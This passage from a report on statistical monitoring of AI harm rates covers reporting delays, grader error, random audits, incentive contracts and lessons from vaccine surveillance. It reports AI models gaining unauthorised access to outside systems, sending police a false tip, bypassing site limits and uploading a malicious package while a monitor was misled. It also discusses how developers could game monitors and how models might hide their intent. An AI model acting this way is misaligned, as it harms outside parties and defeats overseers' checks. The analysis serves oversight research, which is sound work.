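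The reporting fraction can depend heavily on how hard the developer looks. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that it had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. When it scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. If there were only four such incidents, the reporting fraction rose from 0.75 to 1 within weeks, with no change in the models' behaviour.

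New safeguards can also change the fraction of incidents reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. People will now learn of more attempts, and fewer attempts will succeed. The count of attempts could therefore rise after the change, while the count of successful breakouts could fall.

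### Choosing what to send after seeing the results

A single fraction describes a filter that treats all incidents alike. A developer that already knows the outcomes could filter in other ways, some of which do more damage.

Deleting incidents is the mildest form of selective reporting. In the doubling test for alarms, each incident doubles the evidence, so removing one halves it. No matter what the developer deletes or why, the test can raise an alarm on the remaining reports only if it would have raised one on the full record. The false-alarm bound therefore holds under any pattern of deletion, as long as the number of turns is correct.

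Selective timing can mislead even when every report is accurate. Suppose the regulator certifies a category if a sample of 100,000 turns contains four or fewer incidents. At the harmful rate of 10 incidents per 100,000 turns, a sample passes 2.9% of the time. If the developer grades a new sample each week and submits only the best one, the chance of a false certificate is about 26% after 10 weeks and 79% after 52. With an e-process, the developer can use the results to decide when to stop, but not when to start. The 5% limit no longer holds if the developer abandons a bad run and starts again, just as it fails if old turns are dropped from the evidence. To prevent this, the regulator can fix the start date in advance and require the developer to submit every sample drawn after it.

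### Late reports

An incident may also reach the monitor long after it happened. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. Anthropic then published a report on this and other unintended actions.

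Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew of the incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Legal deadlines that start at discovery would not shorten that part of the delay.

The tip was a single event in an internal evaluation, so it is not evidence about the rate of any harm category, but it gives a realistic length for a reporting delay. Suppose every incident in a category takes 81 days to reach the monitor, the developer handles 100,000 sampled turns a week, and the incident rate is 10 per 100,000 turns from the day of release. If the monitor counts turns immediately but incidents only when they arrive, the evidence shrinks for more than 11 weeks before the first incident arrives, and the alarm takes about 43 weeks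 on average. If the monitor instead waits to count each turn until its reporting period is over, the alarm takes about 13 weeks.

Someone has to decide how long that period is. With a four-week cut-off, the alarm could come sooner, but an incident that takes 81 days to surface would never enter the record, which lowers the reporting fraction. A longer cut-off would raise that fraction but delay every decision.

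A backlog can also cause false alarms in monitors that place a new bet every week. Suppose a category is at its tolerated rate of 5 incidents a week, but no reports arrive for ten weeks, and then all 50 delayed incidents arrive in week 11 along with that week's 5. The bet placed at release doesn't raise a false alarm, because it has already lost money on ten weeks of apparently clean turns. But the bet placed in week 11 is settled on 55 incidents when about 5 are expected, which multiplies its stake by more than 100 trillion. The monitor can avoid this by filing each incident under the date of the turn instead of the date of the report.

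While waiting for the labels, the monitor could look for warning signs that don't need them, such as a change in what users ask. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone learned which were fraudulent. The indirect signals caught every simulated change in the transactions' visible features but missed changes that affected only how those features related to fraud. Such signals can also miss an update that makes a language model's answers worse if users keep asking the same questions.

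### Moving incidents between categories

Many incidents fit more than one category, so the developer can choose where to report them. Suppose hate rises from 5 to 10 per 100,000 while harassment stays at 5, and no turn contains both. If the developer files half of the hate incidents under harassment, the reported rates are 5 for hate and 10 for harassment. The monitor will probably raise a false alarm about harassment and miss the rise in hate. Relabelling incidents can therefore break the familywise bound, although deleting them cannot.

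Moving incidents between the two categories does not change their pooled count. Their combined rate stays at 15 incidents per 100,000 turns, and the limit for the pair is 10. A pooled test designed to detect a rate of 15 rejects the claim that both categories are within tolerance after about 277,000 turns on average. That conclusion is correct, and the monitor can report it even if it cannot rely on the labels to identify which category is over its limit. Closed testing already includes such a test for every pair and larger group. If relabelling is likely within a group, the monitor should report the finding for the group and withhold alarms for individual categories.

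Pooling helps only if the incidents stay in the pool. It misses any incident that is moved to an untracked category or that a reviewer reclassifies as harmless. Pooling can also fail when one of the categories is well below its limit. If there had been no harassment incidents, the pair's true total would have been 10, which is within the pooled limit, and splitting the hate incidents evenly between the two categories would have hidden the problem completely.

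### Missing traffic

If the monitor is set for 100,000 turns a week but the real number has grown to 200,000, an unchanged incident rate appears to double. An error in the number of turns has the same effect as a change in the reporting fraction, and the two effects multiply. If each is uncertain by a factor of two, the monitor can reliably detect only increases of more than fourfold.

The choice of denominator can matter far more than that. Three incidents in Anthropic's first scan of 141,000 transcripts come to about 2.1 per 100,000, while four in the later scan of 481 million come to less than 0.001 per 100,000, about 2,500 times lower. Both calculations use true numbers, but the first scan covered cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The second covered all kinds of transcripts, most of which had little chance of containing such an incident.

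Sometimes both the incidents and the turns are missing. Besides the business and coding traffic, Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (which users can choose for individual conversations), OpenAI employees, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They say that they excluded attachments because of a technical limitation and that their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

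Rates for the covered traffic can be perfectly accurate and still say little about the rest. Suppose the sample covers 60% of all turns, with a rate of 5 per 100,000, and the other 40% have a rate of 17.5. The overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 17.5 = 10 .$$

The model as a whole is at the harmful rate, but a monitor that samples only the covered traffic is no more likely than usual to raise an alarm. The excluded conversations may well be different, since people might prefer a temporary chat for sensitive subjects, and conversations with attached files involve different tasks. A tolerated rate should therefore be set for a specified kind of traffic, and a second kind needs its own sample and null hypotheses.

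Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded to its October findings by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. Those evaluations can no longer produce incidents on real websites, so a fall in such incidents after October would not show that the models had become more cautious.

### Grader error

Write $s$ for the grader's sensitivity, the share of real incidents it flags, and $f$ for the share of harmless turns it flags by mistake. Because incidents are rare, the measured rate is approximately

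$$s\theta + f .$$

A drop in $s$ hides harm, just as a drop in the reporting fraction does. A rise in $f$, unlike missing reports, can cause false alarms. If an update to the grader raises $f$ from 0 to 5 per 100,000, a category at its tolerated rate appears to have twice that rate.

Knowing $f$ restores the bound but slows detection. If $f$ is fixed at 5 and $s$ is perfect, the monitor can raise the tolerated measured rate to 10. Doubling the true rate then raises the measured rate only from 10 to 15, and detecting that increase takes about 277,000 turns instead of 155,000.

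Missed incidents are much harder to find than false flags. People can remove false flags by reviewing only the flagged turns, perhaps 10 in every 100,000. But to find incidents the grader missed, they have to read turns it didn't flag. If it misses 5 incidents per 100,000 turns, they must read about 60,000 of those turns for a 95% chance of finding even one. A developer can therefore honestly say that people have confirmed every incident it reports, and still have little idea how many the grader missed.

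Sensitivity may also fall as models become more deceptive. For the misaligned kinds of behaviour, the OpenAI graders read the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. Anthropic found a related failure when it tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the cybersecurity incidents. The monitors caught all but the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. They would have missed that one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation.

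### Random audits

The most direct remedy is for the auditor to choose the turns. A workable procedure might have five steps:

1. The developer logs every turn and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal any later change.
2. The developer files its incident reports for that day.
3. The auditor picks turns at random, using a source of randomness that the developer can neither predict nor influence.
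4. The developer hands over those turns, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint.
5. The auditor grades them with its own graders.

The order matters. A developer that knew the selection before filing its reports could report incidents in the selected turns and nowhere else.

If the auditor tests the incident rate on its own sample, the developer's reporting fraction no longer matters. The auditor needs the sample size already calculated for honest data. Detecting a doubled rate takes about 155,000 turns for one category, or 310,000 with a Bonferroni correction for 20, and the same turns can be used for all 20 categories. At one minute per turn, reading 310,000 turns would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The auditor will need automatic graders for most of the turns, so incidents that the graders miss become a concern again.

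Some turns will be missing from the log. The safe rule is to count each missing turn as an incident, since otherwise the developer could hide incidents by deleting them. But if the developer has deleted one turn in 10,000, perhaps because users asked it to, this rule adds 10 incidents per 100,000 turns to every category, and every category appears to be at the harmful rate. Random audits of rare harms therefore need an almost complete log, or an independent way to confirm that a deletion was legitimate.

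Auditors can read much less if they look where incidents are likely. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias. In a simple version, the auditor's own classifier selects the most suspicious 1% of all turns in the log. If the category is within tolerance, there are at most 5 incidents per 100,000 turns, so the suspicious 1% contains at most 5 per 1,000, however accurate the classifier is. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the classifier catches 80% of incidents. The suspicious turns then contain 8 incidents per 1,000, and the auditor needs to read only about 3,900 of them on average, drawn from 390,000 turns of traffic.

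The classifier's hit rate acts as the reporting fraction here, so the same limit applies. If the classifier detects less than half of the incidents, its counts cannot show that incidents have doubled.

The auditor can also use the audit to check the developer's reports. If the true rate is 10 incidents per 100,000 turns and the developer reports half, 5 per 100,000 go unreported, and an audit of 60,000 turns has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. Showing that reporting is nearly complete takes more turns. If the auditor finds 14 incidents and the developer had reported all of them, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the developer reports at least 0.8 of incidents. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, finding 14 takes about 280,000 turns.

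That is nearly as much work as testing the incident rate directly. But the developer may have reports on far more turns than any auditor could grade, and a narrow range for $r$ makes those reports usable. The result applies only to the period audited, so the auditor has to repeat the audit.

A monitor can use both sources by putting half of the sceptic's dollar on the developer's reports and half on the audit. This delays an alarm from either source by about 36,000 turns at the harmful rate. The alarm still comes quickly if the developer reports honestly, and the audit can still raise one if reports go missing.

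### Access to logs

An outside investigator with access to the logs can look for incidents too rare to appear in a random sample. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

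Anthropic found the transcripts that its first scan had missed, including the fourth incident, while preparing material for METR, before the outside review began. This is one case, but it suggests that outside access can raise the reporting fraction simply by making the developer go through its records again.

Access of this kind does not by itself support a statistical bound. The investigator follows leads, so its chance of examining any given transcript is unknown, and finding no incidents does not establish an upper limit on their rate. The developer may also still decide what goes into the collection. To support a bound, the agreement would have to include random sampling from the complete log for as long as the model is in use.

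The logs should also include the model's reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot see. Williams and colleagues tested how much the reasoning matters by grading replies to the public WildChat conversations with and without it. For the misalignment categories, the estimated rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without. The difference was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear how much less accurate an auditor's estimates would be without the reasoning.

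### Incentives

Another approach is to arrange payments so that a developer with an unsafe model has nothing to gain from taking the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a regulator (the principal) and a drug company (the agent) that knows whether its drug works. In its example, a trial costs \$10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth \$100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses \$5 million on average by running a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth \$1 billion, the company gains \$40 million on average, so it runs the trial. In that case, with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

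Bates and colleagues limit the company's profit in proportion to the evidence. The company pays $C$ for the trial and receives a licence to earn at most $C$ times an e-value against the hypothesis that the drug is ineffective. If the drug is ineffective, the expected e-value is at most 1, so the company cannot make money on average. They prove that only contracts of this form have this property.

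The same contract could in principle reward a developer for evidence that a harm category is below 10 per 100,000, though this is not an application they consider. It would fail if the developer filtered the reports. With a true rate of 10 and full reporting, the expected e-value after 100,000 turns is 1. If the developer reports only half of the incidents, it is

$$e^{5} \times e^{-2.5} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2 ,$$

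so the licence is worth about 12 times what the developer paid. After 200,000 turns it is worth about 148 times as much. A reward that grows with the evidence also makes it more profitable to distort the evidence. Bates and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the trial data come from the drug's true distribution and that the company takes no hidden action that affects the outcome.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. A company whose product is worse than the existing standard does best with the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all, because more data cost money and make a lucky pass less likely. The regulator can allow for this when it sets the p-value threshold. But in their model the company submits real results, and they mention falsification only to say that it carries high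 legal and reputational risks.

The choice of null hypothesis affects which data a developer has reason to share. Under an alarm test, each extra incident report can only bring an alarm closer, so the developer gains nothing by sending more. Under a safety test, the developer cannot earn a certificate without supplying data, so the developer of a safe model has a reason to share as many turns as possible. However, missing incidents invalidate the error bound of the safety test but not that of the alarm test. Switching from an alarm test to a safety test therefore makes sense only with some independent check on the reports.

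Two related schemes also rely on honest data. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, draw information from a company's decision to take part. A company that pays for a test must think it has a reasonable chance of passing, and this puts an upper bound on the share of approvals that are wrong, even for companies that dislike risk. The company's only choice is whether to take part. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, offer a menu of tests with different thresholds, costs and rewards, so that a company's choice reveals how confident it is. They explicitly assume that companies cannot alter the test outcomes, and say that this fits settings with preregistered experiments or externally verified data collection.

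Random audits and fines for unreported incidents could supply that verification. In the contract above, a developer that reports half of its incidents over 100,000 turns makes an expected profit of about $11.2C$. If an audit of 60,000 turns has a 95% chance of finding an unreported incident, a fine of about $12C$ removes that profit. With an audit of 10,000 turns, the chance falls to 39% and the fine has to be about $28C$.

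A fine for any unreported incident would often punish honest developers too. If the true rate is 10 incidents per 100,000 turns and an honest developer's grader misses one in ten, 1 incident per 100,000 turns goes unreported, and the 60,000-turn audit would find at least one unreported incident about 45% of the time. The contract would have to state what share of incidents a grader may miss, and the audit would have to be large enough to distinguish that share from one half.

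## What vaccine and drug surveillance has shown

Medicine has the closest practical record of this kind of monitoring. Since 2005, US researchers have routinely tested new vaccines for several possible side effects at once, often every week. Safety researchers use health records, which show how many people received a product and how many of them fell ill, and voluntary reports, which include only the illnesses that somebody chose to report. A graded sample is like the health records because it shows both turns and incidents. The medical sources below do not discuss AI models, so applying their lessons to harm categories is an extension.

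### Weekly tests on health records

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, founded in 1990, is a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several healthcare organisations. It links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. For each outcome, researchers compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number they would expect without it. If the difference is large enough, they call it a signal, the medical term for an alarm.

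The Datalink's first weekly tests, like the doubling test, used a likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) explains why a fixed alternative was unsatisfactory. If a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, the data will tend to count as evidence of harm in a test designed for a 20% increase, but as evidence of safety in a test designed for a doubling.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. If $O$ is the number of cases so far and $E$ the expected number, the test statistic is

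$$\mathrm{LLR} = O \ln\frac{O}{E} - (O - E) \quad \text{when } O > E,$$

and zero otherwise. This is the log of the likelihood ratio for the rate that best fits the data. The usual threshold of 20 is not valid for a rate fitted to the same data, so maxSPRT needs a higher one. As Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, the analyst fixes the schedule of looks in advance, simulates many histories in which the product is harmless, and records the highest value of the statistic in each. The threshold is the lowest value that at most 5% of these histories exceed.

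For a harm category that the monitor checks continuously up to 400,000 turns, the MaxSPRT threshold is about 3.6. An alarm requires 4 incidents at 10,000 turns, 13 at 100,000 and 34 at 400,000, compared with 6, 12 and 34 for the doubling test. MaxSPRT is quicker to catch a large jump in the first days and about as quick later. But its error bound holds only up to 400,000 turns, and its likelihood ratio is not an e-value, so e-Holm cannot use it.

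### Ten signals, one confirmed

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the Datalink's monitoring, which covered 9.2 million people a year and five vaccines, each with five to seven outcomes chosen in advance. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy and nine were spurious.

Davis describes what appears to be the real signal. Young children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice the seizure risk of those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

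Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. MaxSPRT corrects for repeated looks at one outcome but not for the number of outcomes. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal would be between 72% and 83%. But the expected number of false signals would be less than two, so chance is unlikely to explain all nine signals.

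Yih and colleagues name several other causes:

- imprecise background rates;
- real changes in how common an illness was, or in how doctors coded it;
- unsuitable comparison groups and other confounding;
- wrong diagnosis codes in the records.

Familywise correction guards only against false signals that arise by chance. If the expected count is too low, the evidence for a false signal keeps growing, and a stricter threshold only delays the alarm.

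Later studies still test many outcomes. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. Ten examined at least five outcomes, and the review lists multiple testing among the causes of false signals. Only six studies followed up their signals with a more rigorous study. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* tested 15 outcomes in US children and found signals for two, heart inflammation and seizures. The seizure signal depended on which year the background rates came from.

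A developer monitoring harms can avoid part of this problem by choosing a tolerated rate instead of estimating one. The problem returns if the developer bases that rate on an earlier model's measured rate. Ten incidents in 200,000 turns give a rate of 5 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 9.2.

### Outcomes the vaccine cannot cause

Schuemie and colleagues measured how often bad baselines produce false signals. They tested 93 outcomes that a 2009 swine flu vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe, monthly for nine months. Any signal about these "negative controls" is false. One design compared vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, and the other compared the 28 days after vaccination with other periods for the same people. The table shows the share of testable outcomes that produced a false signal, when the target was 5%.

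| Correction | Compared with last year's rates | Compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Calibration means estimating from the negative controls how large the design's errors tend to be, then adding random errors of that size to the simulations that set the threshold. With last year's rates as the baseline, calibration reduced false signals more than the correction for repeated looks did. But in simulations with biased data, it often made the test miss more real effects. It also assumes that the outcome of interest has the same kind of bias as the controls, which Schuemie and colleagues call "a leap of faith".

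Better record-keeping can create bias too. In an early trial of the Datalink's method, a new whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the old one, which contradicted earlier studies. Davis attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over time, probably because the health plans had improved their data collection. After the researchers corrected for the trend, the new vaccine had the lower risk. A more sensitive grader can distort a comparison of two models in the same way.

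### Records that change after the test

Sequential tests usually assume that old data stay fixed, but a doctor may revise a diagnosis or an audit may remove a case. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, simulated tests that compared illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The false-alarm rate was about 5% with correct data, but rose to 18% when the analysts had wrongly counted three cases as vaccinated.

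Their remedy is to choose in advance the largest number of errors the test should withstand and raise the threshold accordingly. Allowing for three errors kept the false-alarm rate at about 4% when all three occurred. When no errors occurred, this allowance raised the average number of cases needed to detect a doubled risk from 53 to 78.

The same thing happens when human reviewers overturn an AI grader's labels. If they withdraw one incident after the doubling test has reached exactly 20, the evidence falls to 10. Gandhi and colleagues report that some Datalink studies reduce such problems by waiting 12 weeks for the records to fill in before analysing them.

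### Reports without a denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports about medicines in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) does the same for vaccines. Neither records how many people took the product without falling ill, so analysts cannot calculate a rate. They instead look for *disproportionality*, meaning that an event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports.

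Suppose $a$ reports about a drug mention amnesia and $b$ do not, while $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} .$$

A common rule flags the drug if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. The reporting odds ratio, $ad/bc$, is a similar measure.

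*Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to past data from Victoria, Australia, and found that the ratio would have flagged two known vaccine problems 15 and 11 days before the actual alerts.

But the PRR is a poor substitute for a rate. If one AI model produced ten times as many incidents as its competitors in every category, each category would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, so every PRR would be 1. If a developer halved every kind of incident except self-harm, self-harm's share of the reports would rise even though its rate had not changed.

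The ratio also depends on what people report about other products. In 2021, reports solely about COVID-19 vaccines made up 49.2% of all reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Many mentioned heart inflammation, which raised the background share $c/(c+d)$ and lowered the ratio for every other drug. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found 190 drugs with a signal for myocarditis, a form of heart inflammation, across VigiBase, FAERS and a Japanese database, and 280 after removing the vaccine-only reports. This effect is called masking. A wave of complaints about one chatbot's unsafe advice on suicide could likewise hide the same problem in other chatbots.

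Publicity can inflate a signal. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied reports of bone death in FAERS. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of mass litigation, had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of its cases. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.33. The same data also showed masking. All 34 drugs that Qi and colleagues chose because they should not cause bone death had ratios below 1, with a median of 0.16.

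Official attention to a medicine does not always produce an immediate surge in reports. The European Union puts some medicines on a public list for additional monitoring. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) tracked reports on 11 of these medicines for a year before and after listing and found no significant immediate jump for any of them, though reporting did rise gradually.

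Correcting for the number of tests does little to remove these distortions. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of pneumococcal vaccines* found 929 signals in VAERS, all of which survived a correction for multiple testing. Many are probably genuine, such as redness at the injection site, but in a database this large, even a modest reporting bias can produce a highly significant signal.

Voluntary reports are better at revealing problems that nobody has thought to test for. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, an industry paper, traced the signals that the European Union's drug safety committee identified for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. All of them came from individual reports and other traditional surveillance rather than from comparing observed with expected counts. This supports using complaints to find new harm categories and a random sample to test them.

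### A sequential test for 1,800 drugs

Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, tested many hypotheses with repeated looks at the data, a combination they believe nobody had proposed for drug reports before. Their procedure resembles sequential Holm, but it limits the false discovery rate, to 5%, instead of controlling the FWER. It also limits the expected share of cleared drugs that are harmful to 15%. Both limits hold under any dependence between drugs.

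Hankin and Bartroff applied the procedure to amnesia reports in the UK's Yellow Card database, using the 1,800 drugs with the most reports. The null hypothesis for each drug was that amnesia's share of its reports was no higher than the median across the database. The procedure was designed to detect drugs for which that share was at or above the 90th percentile. The regulator did not release the dates of individual reports, so they simulated yearly counts from each drug's real average.

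Hankin and Bartroff describe a single run. The procedure cleared its first two drugs after one simulated year but didn't flag one until after seven years, when it raised an alarm about the sleeping pill zopiclone. The second alarm, about the cholesterol drug simvastatin, came in year 9, and the fifteenth came in year 44. Some of the flagged drugs were already known to be linked with amnesia, though Hankin and Bartroff draw no medical conclusions.

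Part of the delay comes from the number of streams. With 1,800 drugs and any form of dependence allowed between streams, the procedure's formula makes the significance level for the first alarm about six times stricter than Bonferroni's. The level becomes more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the seventh alarm. In separate simulations with ten streams, the procedure needed 45% to 65% fewer observations than a comparable test with a fixed sample size. One run on simulated dates is weak evidence of how the procedure would perform on live reports. Publicity could also distort its results, because it tests a share of reports instead of a rate.

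### Where AI monitoring differs

An AI developer can keep far better records than any drug regulator has. The Vaccine Safety Datalink may miss a vaccination given outside its network, and researchers must work out whether an illness would have happened anyway. A developer can log every turn, and because the incident is in the model's reply, there is no doubt that the model produced it. The developer can also grade last month's turns for a category defined today, as long as those turns were not used to discover the category. A random sample from such a log can be used to estimate incident rates directly, so disproportionality analysis is unnecessary. However, an AI developer usually holds the only complete log of its product, whereas vaccine makers do not run the Datalink.

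Medicines change slowly, but an unannounced change can still mislead people. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes how a new formula of the thyroid drug Eltroxin reached patients there in February 2011. Health professionals did not know about the change, so they did not attribute the resulting hormone problems to it. Similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had already led to hundreds of reports. A developer can change a model's system prompt overnight for all its users, so an outside monitor needs a dated record of every change. But a developer can also withdraw an update within hours, and can run the old and new versions on the same conversations, a comparison that no vaccine study can make.

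An AI developer also controls how incidents are measured, because it can replace its grader whenever it likes. In the Datalink, treating doctors make the diagnoses, and a vaccine maker cannot change how they do it. An auditor could check each new grader on a fixed set of turns that people have already labelled. If the old grader flagged 900 of 1,000 known incidents and the new one flags 800, measured rates will fall by about 11% even if the model has not changed. Checking for new false flags takes many more turns, because false flags can be as rare as the incidents.

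## What familywise control costs, and weaker guarantees

FWER control makes alarms slower. The table gives the average waits with the doubling test, ignoring overshoot. The shares for alpha-spending are $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. The last column gives the number of incidents, beyond those expected at the tolerated rate, that occur before an alarm about a doubled rate if the monitor grades one turn in 1,000.

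| Test | E-value needed | Graded turns if the rate doubles | Graded turns if it rises tenfold | Excess incidents before the alarm if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 20 | 155,000 | 10,000 | 7,750 |
| Bonferroni, 20 categories | 400 | 310,000 | 20,000 | 15,500 |
| Alpha-spending, 20th category | 13,160 | 491,000 | 32,000 | 24,600 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so the first categories added lengthen it most. Going from one category to 20 adds 155,000 turns, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 36,000. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* gives a rough benchmark for the ratio of the Bonferroni wait to the single-category wait, which is $1 + \ln K/\ln(1/\alpha)$ for $K$ categories. For 20 categories and a 5% limit, this is exactly 2.

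Familywise control requires more graded turns before an alarm, but spending more on grading can avoid a delay. If twice as many turns are graded each week, a Bonferroni alarm comes as soon as an uncorrected one would have.

For small increases, the correction also lowers the chance of ever raising an alarm. For a category at 6 incidents per 100,000 turns, that chance falls from about 19% to about 4%.

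### How much closed testing recovers

Closed testing can remove the delay caused by watching other categories, but it cannot raise an alarm faster than a good test of one category alone. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* proves that, for independent streams, no method with FWER control is more likely to flag a bad category by any given deadline than the best 5% test of that category's own data for that deadline. If a method did better, it would also raise too many false alarms when that category was within tolerance and the others were unchanged. In the running example, closed testing can therefore save at most roughly the second 155,000 turns.

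The saving depends on how many categories have gone wrong. With e-Holm, it grows from nothing for one bad category to about 62,000 turns for 15, and reaches the full 155,000 only when all 20 rates double.

Closed testing also outperformed Bonferroni in the paper's simulations and examples. When every null hypothesis was false and there were two streams, a closed test that multiplied likelihood ratios needed an average of 25.1 observations per stream to reject a hypothesis, while Bonferroni needed 32.1. With twelve streams, the averages were 29.5 and 46.0. In another example, GPT-2 large did better than the smaller GPT-2 medium on all ten groups of sentence-completion questions. A closed test confirmed the improvement in nine groups, while Bonferroni confirmed it in four.

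The closed test lost its advantage over Bonferroni when the effect was concentrated in one group. In data from an advertising experiment, one of ten user groups accounted for 74% of the net effect, and both methods identified that group after 3,441 rounds of data. Testing that group alone would have taken 2,943 rounds.

### When the bound is worth the wait

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the developer does in response to an alarm. If each alarm leads the developer to withdraw a model that many people rely on, a false alarm is very disruptive. But controlling the FWER does not limit missed harms, and a real harm continues while the monitor collects stronger evidence.

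Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on the type of harm. By a rough calculation, raising the threshold from 20 to 400 reduces the chance of a false alarm from about 4% to 0.2% for a category at its tolerated rate. For a category whose rate has doubled, it allows about 7,750 more incidents if the monitor grades one turn in 1,000. If one category in ten doubles and the other nine are exactly at their tolerated rates, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least as much damage as about 23,000 incidents. That is plausible for calculator hacking, where an incident is a minor annoyance, but much less plausible for unsafe advice about suicide.

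If a developer decides when to raise alarms by adding up expected losses, the number of categories does not affect the decision for any one of them. Starting to track calculator hacking is then no reason to require stronger evidence for a self-harm alarm. The best argument for a familywise bound is that it supports a promise made in advance. A developer who promises to withdraw a model after any alarm will want to know the chance of a needless withdrawal, and will not want that chance to grow as categories are added.

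### Giving severe categories more of the allowance

Weighted Bonferroni tests keep the familywise bound and shorten the wait for alarms in the categories where delay does the most damage. Each category's threshold is 20 divided by its weight. If four severe categories get a weight of 0.2 each and the other 16 share the remaining 0.2 equally, the thresholds are 100 and 1,600. An alarm about a severe category then takes about 238,000 turns at the harmful rate, compared with 310,000 with equal weights, and an alarm about any other category takes about 382,000.

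The monitor has to decide which harms are severe, which is a moral judgement more than a statistical one.

### Warnings first, confirmation later

A monitor can also set a lower threshold for minor responses than for major ones. For example, it could issue a warning when a category's evidence reaches 20 and an alarm only at 400. The familywise bound would apply to the alarms. If all 20 categories were at their tolerated rates, the monitor would issue about 0.8 false warnings on average over its lifetime, which seems tolerable if a warning only leads to more grading.

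That extra grading can recover most of the lost time. At 100,000 graded turns a week, a doubled rate triggers a warning after about 1.6 weeks. If the monitor then grades 500,000 turns a week, the alarm follows about two days later instead of a week and a half later. The monitor can keep the evidence from before the warning, as long as the additional turns are a random sample of the same traffic.

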